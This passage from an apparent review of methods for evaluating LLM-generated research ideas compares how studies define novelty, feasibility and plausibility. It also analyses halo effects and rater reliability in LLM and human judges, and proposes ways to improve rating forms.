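A judge should give an idea the same novelty score regardless of how well or fully it is described. Liu and colleagues had short descriptions of GPT-6 Astra's ideas expanded into detailed plans, with instructions to keep the central idea unchanged. The table shows how GPT-6 Astra scored their best system.

| Criterion | Short description | Detailed plan |
|---|---|---|
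| Contribution (1–5) | 3.41 | 3.27 |
| Importance (1–5) | 4.18 | 3.95 |
| Soundness (1–5) | 3.93 | 4.28 |
| Novelty compared with the literature (0–100) | 59.9 | 63.1 |
| Quality of the proposal (0–100) | 82.1 | 85.2 |

Soundness and quality scores rose, as one might expect from a fuller plan. Novelty also rose by about three points, although the central idea was supposed to be the same. Liu and colleagues suggest that a fuller description makes it easier to see how an idea differs from earlier work. That would be a legitimate reason for a higher score, but it still means that a system can raise its novelty score by writing more. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the writing stage could add new evidence and design choices, and the judge received a new set of related papers each time.

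Claims of novelty in the text could have a similar effect. In one pair the professor examined, both abstracts described part of their method as "novel". Sternlicht and colleagues had removed results and comparisons with rival methods from the human abstracts, but not claims like these.

To test whether words such as "novel" or "first" raise an LLM judge's scores, researchers could delete only the claims of novelty from each abstract and have the judge score both versions. Any consistent difference would then be due to the words. A correlation between such words and higher scores, even across thousands of abstracts, would not prove that the words raised the scores, because authors with a new method have more reason to use them. Fields also differ in how freely authors claim novelty, and a judge may score some fields higher for other reasons. Comparing only abstracts from the same field and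 year would help, but it would not remove the difference between new and familiar methods.

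## Where definitions differ and criteria overlap

Two studies can each report a feasibility score of 7 out of 10 but measure different things. Raters in one study may have judged whether anybody could test the idea, while raters in the other judged whether it would work. Even within one study, scores for different criteria may partly measure the same thing, such as how much the rater liked the idea.

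### Sixteen names for the criteria

*A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (Li, Padilla et al., 2025) covers 61 studies from 2022 to 2024 in which LLMs helped produce ideas for anything from icons to new materials. Its list of rating criteria comes from ten of these studies and contains 16 names, nine of which appear in only one study each.

Six of the ten studies rated novelty, the most common criterion. Two others rated "innovativeness", which the list describes in much the same way. "Uniqueness" means standing out from other concepts or generated outputs, which is closer to diversity. Three studies rated relevance, two rated feasibility, and one, on hypotheses in social psychology, rated plausibility. That study rated neither novelty nor feasibility, so none of the ten covers all four criteria.

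Plausibility is rarely used as a criterion, partly because many of the studies were about designs, stories or images, and an icon, for example, can't be true or false. But two studies of tools for research ideas also left it out. Li and colleagues describe a plausible idea as logical, realistic and consistent with common sense or knowledge. Claims that are true but counterintuitive would score lower under this definition, as they would under Bao and colleagues' definition of probability.

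### One word, several questions

Newer studies mostly use the common names for criteria but define them differently. In *Agentic-Ideation*, Zhao, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to search the literature and propose ideas. In *Tree-of-Ideas*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the review's, built a system that looks for problems shared by several lines of research. Both teams had LLM judges and human experts score ideas from 1 to 10. The table compares their definitions with those of three studies from earlier sections.

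| Study | What earns a high feasibility score | What earns a high novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | Someone could design an experiment to test it | It adds new elements to the background summary |
| Saraogi and colleagues | A PhD-level researcher could do it in one to two months | It departs from the standard literature, with credit for sophistication and for crossing fields |
| Kumar and colleagues | It is practical, factually correct and not too vague | Few or no researchers have explored it, as far as the rater knows |
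| Zhao and colleagues | It is technically sound and likely to succeed | It offers a new paradigm or a unique solution to an old open problem |
| Li and colleagues (Tree-of-Ideas) | Existing technology is enough, the logic is sound, and someone could design an experiment | The problem or approach is new, differs clearly from earlier work, and comes with adequate references |

The red lamps from the earlier example would score high on feasibility under some of these definitions and low under others. They are easy to test, but a single researcher could hardly finish the trial in two months, and the lamps are not very likely to succeed. Being "likely to succeed" is close to what other studies call expected effectiveness or plausibility, so a low feasibility score from Zhao and colleagues' raters could reflect the same doubt as a low plausibility score elsewhere.

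These differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose the hospital also receives a vaguer hypothesis, that a calmer ward at night will reduce falls because confused patients fall more often. A rater who follows the written descriptions might score the two ideas like this:

| Idea | Feasibility, Bao and colleagues (1–9) | Feasibility, Zhao and colleagues (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Dim red lamps | 9: measurable variables and an obvious experiment | 5: a risky assumption might make it fail |
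| A calmer ward | 5: "calm" is poorly defined, so only a rough test comes to mind | 7: sound, but some details need clarifying |

The lamps rank first on one scale and second on the other, even though the rater made no mistake and did not change their opinion of either idea.

Definitions of novelty can conflict too. Suppose the small Finnish hospital has already published its trial of red lamps. On Bao and colleagues' form, the hypothesis still counts as new if the background summary doesn't mention the trial. On Kumar and colleagues' form, its novelty depends on whether the rater has read the trial. The form in the blind panel study counted every paper online before July 2024, so the hypothesis would be old by that definition. Saraogi and colleagues' raters might mark it down even without the Finnish trial, because changing a lamp is not very sophisticated.

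### Several questions in one item

Li and colleagues ask raters to give a single novelty score based on whether the problem or approach is new, whether the idea combines familiar techniques in a new way, whether it is clear how the idea differs from earlier work, and whether it cites enough related work. An entirely new idea without references could reasonably get a high score or a low one. Raters who agree on all four criteria could still give different scores because they weigh the criteria differently.

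References also count toward another of their criteria, groundedness, which is whether the proposal's claims are based on named papers or results. A proposal with many references can therefore score higher on both criteria. Tree-of-Ideas came first among the automatic systems on both, and this overlap may partly explain why.

Li and colleagues split feasibility into whether the method is technically possible and how complete the experiment plan is. This is an improvement, but they give two different rules for combining the scores. In the instructions for the LLM judges, feasibility is the average of the two. In the notes to the rubric, it is the lower score whenever technical possibility is below 5. A method that contradicts itself might get a 2 for technical possibility and a 10 for its experiment plan. Its feasibility would then be 6 under the first rule and 2 under the second.

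### Do raters keep the criteria apart?

In the blind panel study, Si and colleagues found that reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.854) and novelty (0.725), but barely with their scores for feasibility (0.097). Novelty and feasibility scores were almost unrelated (−0.073).

Excitement and overall quality are probably nearly the same criterion, at least as these reviewers used the form. It is much less certain that novelty and feasibility are separate, because the same reviewer gave all the scores for an idea.

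Novelty and feasibility scores can rise and fall together even if the two qualities are unrelated. One cause is the halo effect, in which a reviewer's general liking for an idea influences both scores. Another, across a whole set of reviews, is that some reviewers score more leniently than others.

The correlation of 0.725 between novelty and overall quality must include some effect of this kind. By Ellis's formula, if the errors in the two scores were independent, the correlation between the scores could not exceed the square root of the novelty scores' reliability. That reliability was about 0.26 for a single reviewer, so the limit would be 0.51. Much of the correlation must therefore come from the reviewers rather than from differences between the ideas.

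A reviewer who wrongly believes that an idea is new has a good reason to think better of it overall, so a mistake about novelty will affect the overall score even when the reviewer is unbiased.

Random noise has the opposite effect and can hide a real relationship. The reliability of a single reviewer's feasibility score was only about 0.12. Suppose the true correlation between novelty and feasibility is −0.4, because original ideas tend to be harder to carry out. If different reviewers had given the two scores, the observed correlation would be

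−0.4 × √(0.26 × 0.12) = −0.07

which is almost exactly what Si and colleagues found. A halo effect could hide an even stronger trade-off, because it pushes the correlation up while the trade-off pushes it down.

Comparing one reviewer's novelty score with a different reviewer's feasibility score for the same idea can reduce the problem, because one person's liking for the idea can't then raise both scores. A feature that impresses everybody, such as a grand name, still can. The panel's reviews would allow this comparison, but there are too few of them to detect a correlation as weak as −0.07, which would probably take a thousand ideas or more.

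Saraogi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.23 between novelty and feasibility and concluded that creativity need not make ideas less feasible. That may be true, but the correlation is based on 30 ratings, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.55. Only six experts gave these ratings, and the one who rated the chemistry proposals gave below-average scores for novelty, feasibility and impact. This raises the correlations between all three, whether the proposals were poor or the expert was strict. Impact correlated more strongly with novelty (0.56) and feasibility (0.44), and it is probably the closest of the three criteria to general approval.

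The human evaluation by Zhao and colleagues looks even more like a single judgment. Their system came first on novelty, significance, feasibility and overall quality, by 8% to 13% each time. Across the six systems, average novelty and average feasibility correlate at 0.99, though their system's large lead accounts for much of this. Their system may really have been better on every criterion, but a halo effect would produce the same result. Their definition of feasibility also makes overlap more likely, because raters who admire an idea will tend to expect it to succeed.

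### Evidence that the criteria differ

Changing how a system generates ideas can show more about whether judges distinguish the criteria than correlating their scores can. Li and colleagues removed the step in which Tree-of-Ideas looks for patterns across lines of research. The LLM judges' average novelty score fell from 6.36 to 5.11, while feasibility rose from 6.59 to 7.00. If the judges had been reporting only general approval, both scores should have moved in the same direction. With only 30 ideas per version, the small rise in feasibility may be due to chance, but feasibility clearly did not fall along with novelty.

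Bao and colleagues have better evidence. Besides the reward model described earlier, they trained versions on scientists' ratings of a single criterion and tested each version on all three criteria. For example, a version trained only on novelty had to pick the more feasible of two hypotheses. The table shows the share of correct choices as a range across the four fields. Guessing would be right half the time.

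| Trained only on | Tested on novelty | Tested on feasibility | Tested on probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.62–0.66 | 0.41–0.49 | 0.44–0.53 |
| Feasibility | 0.43–0.61 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.50–0.57 |
| Probability | 0.52–0.62 | 0.41–0.51 | 0.63–0.70 |

Models trained on novelty ratings did worse than guessing when they predicted feasibility, in every field. If the scientists had based all three ratings on one general impression, a model trained on one criterion should have predicted the others almost as well. Leniency can't explain the result, because it cancels out within each pair.

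The criteria may still be related. The test's accuracy of 0.41 means that the hypothesis with the lower predicted novelty was the more feasible one 59% of the time. This suggests a mild trade-off between novelty and feasibility, which the panel's correlation of −0.073 was too noisy to establish. Part of the trade-off may come from familiarity, since scientists found hypotheses like their own more feasible but less novel. Bao and colleagues call the three criteria "non-redundant" but not necessarily independent, which seems right.

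The models trained on probability did better than guessing on novelty in all four fields, but the models trained on novelty were close to guessing on probability. This is puzzling because a relationship between two criteria should normally appear in both directions. Perhaps the probability models learned to recognize a quality that scientists reward on both criteria, such as a coherent explanation. Chance may also have contributed, especially in chemistry, where there were few ratings.

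### Changing the form and the raters

The simplest remedy is to limit each rating item to one question. Instead of giving one novelty score, raters could say whether they know of an earlier proposal for red lamps, how much the new idea differs from it, and whether the text cites it. Readers could then see which answer caused a low score. Researchers who need a single number can publish their rule for combining the answers, and others can try a different rule.

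Rating more items takes longer, though, and doesn't prevent a halo effect. A rater who likes an idea can still give it high marks on every item, even if the items are narrow.

Giving each criterion to different raters, as Terwiesch and colleagues did for novelty and purchase intent, deals with the halo effect more directly. A person who rates only novelty may still favor ideas they like, but that preference can't also raise the feasibility score. However, with three raters for each of four criteria, every idea needs 12 raters instead of three, and all of them have to read the proposal. A compromise that needs fewer raters is for each rater to score the whole batch on one criterion before starting the next, so that they are less likely to remember the score they gave each idea before.

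Separate ratings are much easier to collect from LLM judges than from human judges, because a developer can ask about each criterion in a new conversation. Li and colleagues ask for all five scores in one answer, so each score may influence the ones after it. Separate conversations would prevent that, but the same model might still give higher scores to the same kind of writing each time. Using different models for different criteria would reduce this shared bias.

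Raters also need to know what to compare an idea with and whose resources to consider. "Is it feasible?" could become "Could a hospital with ten wards complete this trial within a year for $50,000?" A question about novelty should likewise specify the comparison, such as all papers published before a certain date. The limits should suit the decision and the field, unlike the one or two months that Saraogi and colleagues allowed for climate projects.

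Studies should also publish the score for each criterion, not only a sum or an average. Saraogi and colleagues report both, so readers can see how averaging changes the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro tied for first place on novelty but came third on the average of novelty, feasibility and impact. If the average had left out impact, it would have come second. An average also counts overlapping criteria more than once. If a form asks about novelty, excitement, significance and feasibility, and raters answer the first three from the same impression, that impression gets three times the weight of feasibility.

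Readers can also use separate scores to choose the system that suits their needs. In Li and colleagues' evaluation, five experts gave the earlier system Chain of Ideas a slightly higher average than Tree-of-Ideas (6.71 against 6.62). Chain of Ideas scored higher on feasibility and expected effectiveness, but Tree-of-Ideas scored higher on novelty, so a laboratory looking for an unusual direction might reasonably prefer Tree-of-Ideas despite its lower average.

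### The case for one overall score

A laboratory eventually has to decide whether to pursue an idea, and an overall judgment is a direct answer to that question. It can also account for a fatal flaw better than an average of the criterion scores. An idea that scores 9 for novelty, relevance and plausibility but 1 for feasibility still averages 7, though most people asked for an overall judgment would reject it if nobody could ever carry it out.

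An overall score can also reflect qualities that the form's criteria don't cover. In Zhao and colleagues' human evaluation, SciMON had a higher average than SciPIP across novelty, significance and feasibility (6.10 against 6.03), but the experts gave SciPIP the higher overall score (5.87 against 5.76). Differences this small may be due to chance, but the experts may also have noticed something outside the three criteria. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey must also have had reasons for their preferences that the survey form did not cover.

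Defining criteria does not necessarily make ratings more consistent. The Duke scientists repeated their overall scores about as reliably as their scores on the most reliable of the eight defined scales. If the separate scores mostly reflect one general impression, asking raters for that impression directly is quicker and less misleading.

The main objection to an overall score is that it hides the rater's priorities. The blind panel's overall scores correlated closely with excitement but hardly at all with feasibility, perhaps because most of the proposals were feasible. A hospital manager with a small budget could not use these overall scores to find the ideas worth trying, and could not adjust them without knowing the feasibility scores.

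A study can ask one group of raters for only an overall judgment and another group to rate the separate criteria. If the separate scores predict the overall ones well, after allowing for noise, the criteria probably cover most of what matters to the raters. If they don't, the first group's written reasons may show which criterion is missing.
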